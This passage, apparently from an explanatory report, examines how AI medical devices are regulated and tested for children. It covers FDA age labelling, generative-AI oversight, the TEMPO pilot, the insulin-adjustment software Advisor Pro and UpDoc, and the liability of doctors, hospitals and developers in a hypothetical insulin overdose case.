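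The vaguer labels should give hospitals little reassurance. None of the 102 devices with these labels had a registered clinical trial in its FDA documents, whereas six of the 42 with specific ages did. Companies do not report trials consistently, so a missing trial number does not prove that nobody tested the device on children. But Brewster and colleagues found that only 19% of the 149 devices they studied came with any report that children's data was used in development.

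Even a specific age range can rest on little evidence. The 2025 study covered 101 high-risk devices, mostly without AI, that the FDA had reported to Congress as paediatric between 2008 and 2017. Only 33 had been studied in anyone under 18, and for two of those the only minor was one 17-year-old. Only 13 of the 33 had a specific age range for children in their indications. Seven other devices had one although their study summaries covered only adults or gave no ages. One device was tested in older adults weighing at least 36 kilograms, yet one version of it was for children aged one to eight who weighed no more than 25 kilograms.

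### Off-label use and what might replace it

When there is no device for children, paediatricians often use the adult one off-label. Zapotoczny and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% to 75% of medical devices or drugs are used this way. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* (2026) describes AI devices as the fastest-growing part of the problem. For the 565 devices whose indications give no age, it is unclear whether using one on a toddler for the condition on the label counts as off-label use.

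American law permits off-label use because the FDA regulates the products companies sell and the claims they make, and leaves the practice of medicine to clinicians and the states. Once a device is legally on the market, federal law expressly lets practitioners use it for any condition in their own patients. Banning off-label use would do harm, because a child's alternatives may be an older and less effective device, a drug or an operation.

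Off-label use of a trained model is riskier in one way than off-label use of a drug. A doctor can start a drug at a low dose and watch the child's response, but a probability on a screen looks the same whether or not the model has ever processed a child's data. The chest X-ray models that flagged enlarged hearts in healthy infants gave no warning that their results were unreliable for infants.

The two studies suggest several remedies. The FDA could require a standard age field on every device label, in a searchable database rather than a PDF. A company that wants to label its product for all ages could have to report how the product performs in children or justify leaving this out. The FDA could also approve a plan at the outset for extending an adult device to children as data come in, much as Britain's draft regulations would let developers change software under an agreed plan. Federal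 agencies could fund shared collections of children's data. Congress took similar steps for drugs in 2002 and 2003, passing laws that introduced labelling rules for children.

The main objection to demanding more evidence from children is cost and delay. Zapotoczny and colleagues themselves warn that it can discourage companies from making paediatric products at all, which would leave doctors with more off-label use. Many of these companies probably cannot absorb the expense, as 61% have only one AI device on the market. Gathering data also takes time. The NeoCLIP research project needed 16 years of X-rays to assemble about 20,000 images of newborns' chests. The FDA's review is a smaller part of the delay, taking a median of 162 days for devices with specific paediatric labels and 134 for the others.

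This objection is reasonable against compulsory trials in children, but much weaker against an age field. A company already knows the ages of the patients it tested, or can find out, and recording them takes little work. Some companies would write "18 and over" to be safe. A children's hospital would then at least know that its use of the device was off-label, and could test it on its own patients first.

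### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Generative AI makes testing harder because its output can vary from one use to the next. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use it. On its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal, and that it does not consider whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper contains 26 questions, on topics including risk, testing before sale, monitoring afterwards and AI agents.

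The paper would sort devices by how much harm a wrong output could do and how independently the device acts. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) labels these clinical significance and autonomy. A program that summarises a guideline for a paediatrician would be low on both, while a chatbot that told the girl's parents how much antibiotic to give, with no clinician in between, would be high on both.

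The FDA also raises the idea of testing a device's competencies, somewhat as medical schools examine trainees. The competencies under discussion include weight-based dosing and handling special populations, both of which matter for children. A tester could give the device the same case at 6, 16 and 60 kilograms, or change the unit from kilograms to pounds, and check whether the dose changes correctly. Such tests are inexpensive and do not involve sick children, but they cannot show how well the device works with real families.

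The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking whether to do this. Lenz observes that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice.

The trade could go badly for children because there are so few of them in the data. If a device assessed 10,000 patients a year, 400 of them children, and made an error in 1% of adults and 3% of children, it would make 96 errors in adults and 12 in children, an overall rate of 1.08%. A company that expected 1% would see nothing wrong. Only a breakdown by age would show that the rate in children was three times as high, and with 12 cases it might take another year or two to be sure.

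The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be accountable for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also asked for manufacturers to be accountable. The group wants supervised test programmes run jointly by federal and state authorities, according to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

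Business groups worry more about overreach. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the framework's two axes but asks the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that is not legally a device. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and deter investment.

The hospitals' argument is especially strong for children, because a single hospital may see too few patients of a given age to measure an error rate, while a developer can combine results from all its customers. But if the product is labeled only for adults, the developer can reply that the hospital chose to use it on a child.

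### A pilot with almost no children

The FDA is already trying a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO. Its launch notice, *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), ties the pilot to ACCESS, a new way for Medicare to pay for technology in the care of chronic conditions. Manufacturers can supply devices to ACCESS participants before the FDA has authorised the devices for that use, while collecting data on how patients fare. The agency expects manufacturers to apply for authorisation eventually.

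Manufacturers may also ask the FDA not to enforce its research rules on informed consent and ethics review, according to the agency's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot covers conditions including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain, depression and anxiety.

The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) names the glucose-monitor company Dexcom as the first participant in the pilot, chosen in July. Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* reports four participants by 21 August. SonderMind is making an app for adults with depression or anxiety aged 22 and over, the age at which the FDA's paediatric range ends. Limbic's Unpacked uses an AI voice agent to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy to Medicare patients. Cadence Solutions helps clinicians adjust blood pressure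 drugs for adults. Limbic and Cadence both use generative AI.

Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* describes Unpacked as the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States with the FDA's explicit knowledge. An earlier product, UpDoc, received clearance in 2025, but its voice agent has only a limited role.

The FDA's published Q&A on the pilot sets no minimum age. Minors are still almost entirely outside it, because Medicare mainly covers people 65 and over, along with some younger people with disabilities or kidney failure. Dexcom's listing gives no age limit either, but its program is also for patients in ACCESS.

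Leaving children out of TEMPO protects them from devices whose effectiveness the FDA has not yet evaluated, but it also means that the evidence will come almost entirely from adults, many of them over 65. If the FDA authorises a therapy agent on that evidence and the device's label does not specify an age, a clinic could immediately offer it to a fourteen-year-old.

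## An AI system that adjusts children's insulin doses

DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends changes to the insulin plans of people over six with type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin. Its label, unlike those of most AI devices, gives a minimum age for children. A clinician must approve the recommendations before the family receives them. DreaMed Diabetes, the Israeli company behind the software, now sells it as part of a product called endo.digital.

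A child with type 1 diabetes needs insulin day and night. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to seizures or unconsciousness. If the child gets too little, glucose rises, which damages organs over the years and can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Families work out the daily doses using settings from the clinic. Those settings go out of date as the child grows and habits change, but clinicians typically adjust them only every several months, according to Tyler and Jacobs (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*.

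### Three settings and one formula

Advisor Pro analyses three weeks of insulin doses, meals and glucose readings from a finger-prick meter or a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor worn on the body. For a child with an insulin pump, the software can recommend changes to three settings, defined in DreaMed Diabetes' *endo.digital Platform HCP User Manual* (2023). The *basal rate* is the amount of insulin the pump delivers continuously, in units per hour. The *carbohydrate ratio* is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. The *correction factor* is how far one unit lowers blood glucose, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

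The last two settings determine the dose at each meal:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor

Suppose a nine-year-old boy is about to eat 45 grams of carbohydrate. His glucose is 220 mg/dL and his target is 120. With a ratio of 15 and a correction factor of 60, he needs 3 units for the food and 1.67 for the high reading, or 4.67 in total. If the clinic changes the settings to 12 and 50, he needs 3.75 plus 2, or 5.75 units, 23% more. Lowering these settings raises the dose, which a hurried reader could easily get backwards.

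If the new settings are right for him, the old dose would leave him at about 174 mg/dL, still inside the usual target range of 70 to 180. But if the old settings were right, the new dose would take him down to about 55, well into hypoglycaemia. So an unnecessary increase can be more dangerous than a missed one, and it would affect every meal until somebody changed the settings again. These figures leave out insulin still active from earlier doses, which real pumps allow for.

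### The ADVICE4U trial

The main test of the software is a randomised trial called ADVICE4U. Nimri, Battelino and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system*. The participants were 10 to 21 years old and used insulin pumps. For six months, they received new settings every three weeks, based on either the software's recommendations or the judgement of physicians at specialist diabetes centres.

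Reviews disagree about how many people the trial randomised. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* gives 122, while Yousif, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes*, give 108, with 54 in each group. The figure of 108 is almost certainly right, because the investigators report it in the NextDREAM Consortium's *Nature Medicine publishes results reporting equal clinical outcome* (2020). The larger number may include people who enrolled but dropped out before randomisation.

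The software group's time in the target range was "non-inferior" to the physician group's, meaning that any shortfall was smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The software group was also non-inferior on readings below 54 mg/dL. HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, fell by 0.32 percentage points in the software group and 0.19 in the physician group. Only the software group's fall was statistically significant, but the two ranges of uncertainty overlap too much for this to show that the software was better.

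The software group had no severe adverse events, and Yousif and colleagues report that the physician group had some. But with only 54 patients, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of about one patient in 18 over six months.

The consortium also reports that 85% of the physicians who used the software wanted to keep using it, but not how often they changed or rejected its recommendations. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the result came from the software and how much from physicians correcting it.

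The comparison was demanding because few patients have a specialist revising their settings every three weeks. If the software makes such frequent changes practical, it could help ordinary patients more than its tie with specialists suggests. ADVICE4U did not test this because it had no group receiving ordinary care. It also had no participants under ten, although the software's label covers children from just over six. A charitable trust funded the trial through DreaMed.

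There is little later evidence from everyday use. Yousif and colleagues point out that nobody had assessed how well the result carries over to ordinary clinics, and that the algorithm is not fully public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of it is a trained model and how much is rules written by people. *Artificial intelligence-driven therapeutics for disease modification in type 1 diabetes*, a September 2026 article, still cites ADVICE4U in discussing automated adjustment of insulin settings.

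### Experts who disagree half the time

Agreeing with a specialist is less impressive if specialists disagree with each other. In *Adjustment of insulin pump settings in Type 1 diabetes management*, Nimri, Oron and colleagues gave 17 physicians from 11 countries the pump and glucose data of the same 15 patients, whose average age was 18. They then compared the physicians' recommended changes with one another and with Advisor Pro's.

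| Setting | Agreement on direction, physician with physician | Agreement on direction, software with physician | Difference in size of change, physician with physician | Difference in size of change, software with physician |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basal rate | 51.8% | 49.5% | 17.1% | 11.7% |
| Carbohydrate ratio | 54.2% | 55.3% | 14.6% | 10.1% |
| Correction factor | 49.8% | 47.6% | 23.9% | 25.5% |

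Two physicians looking at the same data agreed only about half the time on which way to move a setting. Random answers would agree a third of the time if up, down and unchanged were the only choices and equally likely. The software's recommendations differed from the physicians' no more than another specialist's would have. But the study cannot show that the software's doses were right, because there was no agreed right answer to compare them with. ADVICE4U is better evidence because it measured patients' outcomes.

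The FDA nevertheless accepted this kind of comparison. According to Innolitics' *AI/ML, Software as a Medical Device, Real-World Evidence, Pediatric*, DreaMed used 17 experts' recommendations for 15 patients to establish the clinical validity of a version cleared in 2019.

Disagreement among physicians also weakens clinical review as a safeguard. A physician who would lower a setting that the software recommends raising has little reason to conclude that the software is wrong, because a colleague might well have raised it too. Clinicians could record their own judgement first and send every disagreement with the software to a second reader, but this would be impractical if half the cases needed one.

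### The FDA's conditions

Advisor Pro analyses patterns of glucose readings, so it counts as a medical device even though a clinician reviews its advice. The FDA authorised it in June 2018 through the De Novo route. The FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018) put it in the middle risk class and set *special controls*, which are extra requirements that also apply to later products of the same type.

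Under these controls, the developer must specify what data the software needs and how it generates its recommendations. The developer must also supply "robust data" on clinical validity, show that users understand the advice, and limit dosing errors. The labelling must identify compatible insulins and devices and warn about situations that could distort the advice, such as travel across time zones. The software must not be intended for automated insulin dosing.

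The original evidence was thin. Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro* reproduces the FDA's decision summary, which describes two small studies. In one, DreaMed compared the software's recommendations for 15 children and adolescents with those of nine specialists. The other, at a children's hospital in Israel, compared six patients whose treatment followed the software with seven treated on a physician's advice. Time in range rose in the software group, but the FDA judged the two studies "not sufficient to demonstrate increased effectiveness". It decided that the likely benefit was convenience, since quicker analysis would save clinicians time and let patients have their settings adjusted more often.

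The FDA authorised the software on the condition that a health care professional reviews and approves its recommendations before they reach the patient. The professional can accept, change or reject each one. The 2018 summary warns that professionals may rely too heavily on the recommendations without considering the clinical context.

DreaMed later extended the software to people who inject their insulin, and to type 2 diabetes in patients over ten. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for that version cites a survey of experts, not a trial in patients, as support. The FDA (2023) cleared the product under its present name, endo.digital, with the same age limits.

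All these versions generate advice "without considering the full clinical status of a particular patient". DreaMed's manual for clinicians lists 19 factors the algorithm doesn't take into account, including the patient's age, weight, illnesses, use of steroids, extreme physical activity and recent severe hypoglycaemia. Some of these affect the glucose readings indirectly, but the software can't determine why a reading is high.

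Suppose the nine-year-old took steroid tablets for asthma in the last of the three weeks. Steroids raise blood glucose, so his readings would resemble those of a child who needs more insulin. If the software recommended settings of 12 and 50 because of those readings, he might start using them after the steroids had worn off, and the insulin for his usual meal could then lower his glucose to 55.

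### What a clinician can check in two minutes

The clinician is supposed to supply what the software lacks, which takes time. A clinic that reviewed 300 children every three weeks would have 100 recommendations to approve each week. This would take nearly 17 hours at ten minutes each, or just over three hours at two minutes each. The safeguard depends on careful review, which reduces the time saving that the FDA counted as a benefit.

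Clinicians can come to approve an AI system's recommendations almost automatically. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a different system on specialist hospital wards in China, where physicians adopted 98.9% of its insulin recommendations. The patients were adults with type 2 diabetes, and over five days their glucose control was about as good as under senior endocrinologists. Most of the advice was therefore probably sound, and accepting sound advice is not automation bias. But that rate doesn't show whether the physicians would have noticed a bad recommendation. To find out, a clinic could mix deliberately wrong recommendations into simulated cases and count how many its staff approved.

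A clinician's approval may affect who is liable for a wrong dose, but it protects the child only if the clinician looks for what the software missed. Repeating the software's analysis of three weeks of data is a poor use of two minutes. It would be better for a nurse or a short form to ask the family, before the recommendation appears, whether the child has been ill, taken steroids, travelled, changed diet or had a severe low. The parents know most of the answers, and the boy's mother would have mentioned the steroids.

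The clinic should also ask whether the family changed any settings themselves. According to the manual, the software calculates its changes as a percentage of the settings in the pump when the data were uploaded. If the parents had strengthened the carbohydrate ratio from 15 to 12 the day before the upload, the software would apply a further 10% change to the 12, although nearly all the data came from the weeks at 15.

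Some safeguards work even when nobody is paying attention. The algorithm limits how far it will move a setting and discards data it classifies as invalid, and if a child wears a continuous monitor, its readings can reveal a bad change within hours. Families may still hesitate to question a dose. One of the software's standard tips for patients is that "trusting the Bolus Calculator's recommendation" may lead to better results. This is sensible advice when the settings are right, but it discourages questions that might reveal a wrong setting.

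Families may not know that software was involved. The National Library of Medicine's entry for the patient app, *Diary Mobile App*, states only that the clinician "may have been assisted" by the algorithm before approving the plan.

### Automated insulin delivery

Many children now use systems that change their insulin without a clinician approving each dose. In *automated insulin delivery*, also called a closed loop, a glucose monitor sends a reading every one to five minutes to a control algorithm on the pump or a phone. The algorithm predicts glucose over the next few hours and raises, lowers or pauses the insulin. With a reading every five minutes, it makes 288 dosing decisions a day, too many for anyone to approve each one.

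Most of these systems are *hybrid*, meaning that the user still has to count carbohydrates and announce each meal. For a small child, parents, nursery staff or teachers have to do this. They also have to notice when the pump malfunctions, and give the child sugar if glucose falls too low, because the system can pause insulin but cannot give sugar.

The evidence from children is much stronger for automated insulin delivery than for Advisor Pro. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* (Edris, Mohamad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten randomised trials with 888 participants aged 1 to 18. In one trial, children aged two to five used Control-IQ for 13 weeks, and the share of time their glucose was in the target range rose from 56.7% to 69.3%. In the group on standard care, it rose from 54.9% to 55.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 12.4 percentage points,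 or about three hours a day. Another trial found a gain of 11 percentage points in children aged 6 to 13.

None of the ten trials found that automation increased the time children spent with low glucose. But in the trial of two- to five-year-olds, 60% of the automated group had an adverse event, compared with 32% of the other children. Most of these events were high glucose caused by problems with the infusion set, the tubing and small tube under the skin that carry the insulin. If that tube is blocked, the algorithm can keep setting doses that never reach the child. An adult has to find the fault and replace the set.

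Benefits also depend on whether families keep the automation switched on. In one trial that used the same control algorithm with two sets of hardware, the automation was typically in use 93% of the time with one set and 40% with the other. All ten trials took place in Europe or the United States, so they provide little evidence about families with less access to equipment and specialist support.

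The closed loop has better results with less clinical approval, and one likely reason is that it gets rapid feedback on its doses. If it gives slightly too much insulin, it can detect the falling glucose within minutes and cut back. A wrong setting from Advisor Pro could stay in place for weeks, so checking it beforehand matters more. Feedback is only a partial explanation, because no trial in the review compared the two approaches, and the control groups in the closed-loop trials did not have specialists revising their settings every three weeks.

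Automated insulin delivery is now the preferred option for children wherever it is available under international guidelines, according to Edris and colleagues. Advisor Pro's label excludes patients who use automated delivery, so the system is only for children on injections or conventional pumps. The exclusion partly depends on the clinician, because the software can't always detect that a pump has been running in closed-loop (automated) mode. The manual instructs clinicians to check the mode and reject the recommendations if the pump has been running in closed loop.

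### What the FDA cleared UpDoc to do

UpDoc, which uses a language model in insulin treatment, is not cleared for children. According to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026), its maker describes it as the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind to include language models that talk to patients. On 23 December, the FDA (2025) cleared it only for people aged 18 and over with type 2 diabetes. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* specifies that patients with type 1 diabetes should not use it.

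A clinician enters a treatment plan with a starting dose, a maximum, a glucose target and rules for adjustment. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by voice or text. A separate part of the software, not the language model, applies the clinician's rules to calculate the next dose, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. One adjustment cannot exceed 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

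This design lets a clinician approve the rules once instead of approving every dose, and it prevents the language model from inventing a dose. The input can still be wrong, however. If the system transcribed a spoken glucose reading of 115 as 150, it would apply the rules correctly to the wrong number. Similarly, the hospital computer in San Francisco correctly multiplied a dose that a doctor had entered in the wrong unit.

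The company submitted software, security and usability tests but no clinical trial. The closest evidence in the review by Rodrigues and colleagues is a small eight-week trial of an Alexa-based voice assistant that also followed clinician-approved rules. Adults with type 2 diabetes who used it reached their optimal insulin dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. They also averaged 7.3 dose adjustments, compared with 1.6, so the benefit may have come from more frequent changes rather than from the conversation.

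The FDA also approved a plan that lets UpDoc's maker add certain features, including carbohydrate counting, without a new submission. The changes must stay within the cleared use, so a version for children would need a new submission. A doctor could still legally prescribe the current version off-label for a sixteen-year-old with type 2 diabetes, although the company's usability tests included only adult patients.

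## Who would be liable if an AI-assisted insulin plan harmed a child

Advisor Pro and UpDoc both depend on a clinician to approve a plan or its rules. If such a plan injured a child in the United States, the family would seek compensation under negligence and product liability law. Both are mostly state law, so the answers vary by state, and few court decisions deal with AI. *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes how Neel Guha of Stanford and a colleague reviewed 51 cases in which patients alleged physical injury from AI or other software.

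A brief search in December 2026 found no claim, settlement or judgment from 2025 or 2026 over an injury to a child in AI-assisted clinical care, though it could easily have missed confidential settlements and local court filings. The nearest case is a privacy class action that accuses Dayton Children's Hospital of letting a vendor use recorded conversations to improve its own products (Van Alstin, 2026, *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*). Adults have begun to sue over injuries, but the suit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* is against a chatbot company.

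### A hypothetical claim

In the following hypothetical claim, a ten-year-old girl with type 1 diabetes wears an insulin pump and a glucose sensor. Her clinic uses software with the same label as Advisor Pro. She breaks her wrist, and her parents give her acetaminophen (paracetamol) for ten days. The drug makes readings from her model of sensor falsely high.

The software treats the readings as real and recommends more insulin. It proposes lowering her carbohydrate ratio from 15 to 12 and her correction factor from 60 to 50, and raising her overnight basal rate from 0.50 to 0.55 units an hour. Her doctor approves all three changes in 40 seconds. She has stopped taking the painkiller by the time the new settings reach the pump.

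At dinner her glucose is 160 mg/dL, her target is 120, and she eats 60 grams of carbohydrate. The old settings would have given her 4.67 units of insulin, but the new ones give her 5.8. The higher basal rate adds another 0.4 units over eight hours. If each unit actually lowers her glucose by 60 mg/dL, the combined extra 1.5 units take her to about 28 instead of 120. The sensor's alarm sounds, but her parents sleep through it. She has a seizure before dawn and survives with lasting memory problems.

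The label makes this case harder for the clinic. The FDA's summary of one version of Advisor Pro warns against using it for patients on medicines that might affect glucose readings, and refers clinicians to the sensor's warnings to identify those medicines. The family sues the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

### The doctor

To win a negligence claim, the family must prove that the doctor owed the girl a duty of care, breached it, and injured her as a result. They must show that each point is more likely than not. The duty is beyond dispute because she was the doctor's patient.

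Whether the doctor breached the standard of care would depend on what that standard was, which expert witnesses would describe to the jury. An expert's opinion that the dose was too high would do little on its own to help the family, because specialists often disagree about whether to raise or lower a setting, as the study by Nimri and colleagues showed. The law in most states protects a doctor who follows a respectable minority of the profession, so a doctor who raised the dose for a defensible reason would probably not be liable.

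The family has a better argument about how the doctor reviewed the recommendation. The label warned about medicines, but the doctor never asked about them and, according to the software's log, approved the recommendation in 40 seconds. Courts generally let jurors consider a manufacturer's warnings as evidence of the standard of care, though they usually want an expert to explain them. The doctor might reply that other competent specialists approve recommendations just as quickly. That defence would get stronger as quick approval became more common, because the standard of care largely follows what competent doctors do.

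The hospital's lawyers may dispute causation because the girl played football that afternoon, and exercise can lower glucose for hours. If it lowered hers by 40, her glucose would have fallen to a normal level of about 80 on the old settings, so the seizure would not have happened without the extra insulin. The doctor's mistake does not have to be the only cause. The family must also show that asking would have made a difference, which is easy here because her mother would have mentioned the painkiller.

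The doctor's position would be different if the software had been right, or if the doctor had rejected its advice:

| Software's advice | Doctor's response | Likely position under current malpractice law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Follows it | Usually no injury. If the child is harmed anyway, the doctor probably met the standard of care |
| Right | Rejects it | If the child is harmed, the doctor is usually safe as long as the chosen dose was within accepted practice, but the family can use the rejected advice as evidence |
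| Wrong | Follows it | The girl's case. The doctor is liable if a competent doctor would have caught the error |
| Wrong | Rejects it | No injury and no claim |

Doctors who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. That limits the harm from bad advice but wastes advice that is better than normal practice. If using AI becomes part of the standard of care, rejecting correct advice will become riskier. For now, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), American malpractice law generally holds physicians responsible for negligence even when AI is involved, and vendors have limited exposure.

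### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Jurors may judge liability differently from lawyers. In 2021, the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, each participant read one of four stories in which a patient was harmed. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice.

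Participants were most favourable to doctors who accepted advice to give standard care. They also tended to find it reasonable for a doctor to accept nonstandard advice, although under conventional doctrine that doctor would probably be liable. Rejecting nonstandard advice and giving standard care did not protect the doctor in the same way. If real jurors think like this, the girl's doctor might get more sympathy than the table suggests.

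Doctors face a larger legal risk when they disagree with an AI that is right. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 participants a simulated lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer (*NEJM AI*, 2025). *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that when the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Without AI, the figures were 56.3% and 65.2%. Bernstein concluded that if radiologists miss something the AI correctly finds, it "could be worse for them" than missing it without AI (quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

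Fewer participants blamed the radiologist after learning how often the AI was wrong. A hospital's records of its software's false alarms could therefore help its doctors in court, as well as help the hospital find faults in the software.

A 2026 follow-up tested whether mock jurors would be less likely to blame a radiologist who had reviewed a scan twice. The AI had flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist concluded that there was none. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of the jurors found fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when there had been two reviews. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the jurors were judging how carefully the doctor had worked. A record that the girl's doctor had looked at her data both before and after seeing the recommendation might have helped in the same way.

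Together, these experiments suggest that lay people are fairly forgiving of a doctor who follows bad AI advice but judge harshly one who overrides good advice. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to click "approve" when in doubt, in addition to ordinary automation bias. Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, meaning extra scans and tests that mainly protect the doctor. In insulin treatment, the defensive step might be a phone call to the parents, which would be easy and useful.

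Real trials differ from these experiments because jurors deliberate together, hear experts from both sides and follow a judge's instructions. Most claims also settle before reaching a jury. None of the experiments involved a child or an insulin dose, so they are better evidence of the direction of these biases than of their size in a case like the girl's.

### The hospital

The hospital may have to pay even if it did nothing wrong itself. Under *vicarious liability*, an employer is responsible for the negligence of employees acting within their jobs. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a hospital can still be liable for them if it presented them as its own staff and the family reasonably relied on that. A family that went to the diabetes clinic at a children's hospital could often argue this.

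The family can also claim that the hospital was negligent. It chose the software, decided how many recommendations each doctor had to review, and could have added a question about medicines to the form that families complete. If it allowed two minutes for each review, it would have difficulty blaming the doctor for being quick. A log showing that doctors approved nearly every recommendation could also count against the hospital, because the family would ask why nobody had investigated.

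Courts have not settled how much a hospital must investigate a product. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective product that the treating doctor had selected. It left open whether the hospital had a duty to investigate the product's safety, but doubted the value of making hospitals duplicate the FDA's work with far less data.

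That reasoning applies only partly to AI. A single children's hospital cannot repeat a developer's validation study, but much of the software it uses has had no regulatory review. Only the hospital can check its staff's workload, the settings and past incidents, and doing so needs no large dataset. A court could reasonably demand these checks without requiring hospitals to test every algorithm.

Avoiding software altogether would not remove the risk of liability. Stanford HAI (2024), a policy brief from the university's AI institute, notes that older decision support has prevented injuries and malpractice claims, so failing to adopt new tools could eventually count as harmful. A clinic that left several months between dose adjustments, while others used software to adjust doses every three weeks, might one day have to justify the longer gap.

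### The developer

The family could sue the developer for negligence, and would probably add a *product liability* claim. Product liability makes a company responsible for injuries caused by a defective product, in principle even if the company took all possible care. A product can be defective because of its manufacture, its design or inadequate warnings. Manufacturing defects seldom matter for software, because every copy is the same.

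The developer's first defence would be that its software is not a product. American courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to medical software, often treating it as a service that advises a doctor who makes the decision. This argument is weaker for software that acts by itself, especially inside a physical device like a pump. Courts may also be changing their approach. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, as saying that courts are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Since January 2026, a California law has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation or blame someone else.

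If the court accepted that the software was a product, the family would argue that its design was defective because a safer one was practical. The program could have asked about painkillers before recommending more insulin. Adding a question costs very little, and the developer evidently knew about the danger, since it had warned users. The developer might answer that doctors ignore software that asks too many questions, and the alert fatigue in Pablo Garcia's case gives that answer some support.

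A claim about inadequate warnings would be harder to win. Under the *learned-intermediary rule*, a company that adequately warns the doctor about a prescription product does not also have to warn the patient. The FDA authorised Advisor Pro for prescription use only, and its label included the warning. The family could argue that a sentence in a long document is inadequate when the approval screen does not repeat it. They would then have to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did, which is difficult if the doctor spent 40 seconds on the review. The rule also fits less well when software advises patients directly, as UpDoc does, because the doctor no longer passes on all the advice.

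#### Why premarket approval protects a company

Federal law can block some claims. The statute on medical devices stops states from imposing safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury's verdict can count as such a requirement, because the jury is deciding that a company's design was not safe enough.

Under US Supreme Court rulings, whether a patient can sue a device maker under state law depends partly on the device's FDA route to market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a failed pacemaker cleared through 510(k). The Court let the claims proceed because 510(k) clearance establishes that a device is equivalent to an older one, not that it is safe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter with premarket approval had ruptured in a patient's artery. The Court blocked the state claims because the FDA had reviewed the device itself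 for safety and effectiveness. A patient can still sue over such a device if the company broke the FDA's requirements.

Very few AI devices have premarket approval, so almost no AI developers have the protection in *Riegel*. Developers of software that is exempt from device rules have no federal device requirements to rely on either. The developer in the girl's case could argue that the special controls set for insulin software through the De Novo route are specific federal requirements, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on this.

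Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first hybrid closed-loop system in the United States, went through premarket approval in 2016. Oddly, the family of a child with diabetes could therefore have more trouble suing over a pump that changes doses by itself than over software whose recommendations a doctor has to approve. The justification is that the FDA examined the pump more thoroughly, but this does little to help a child injured by the pump.

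### Contracts between hospitals and vendors

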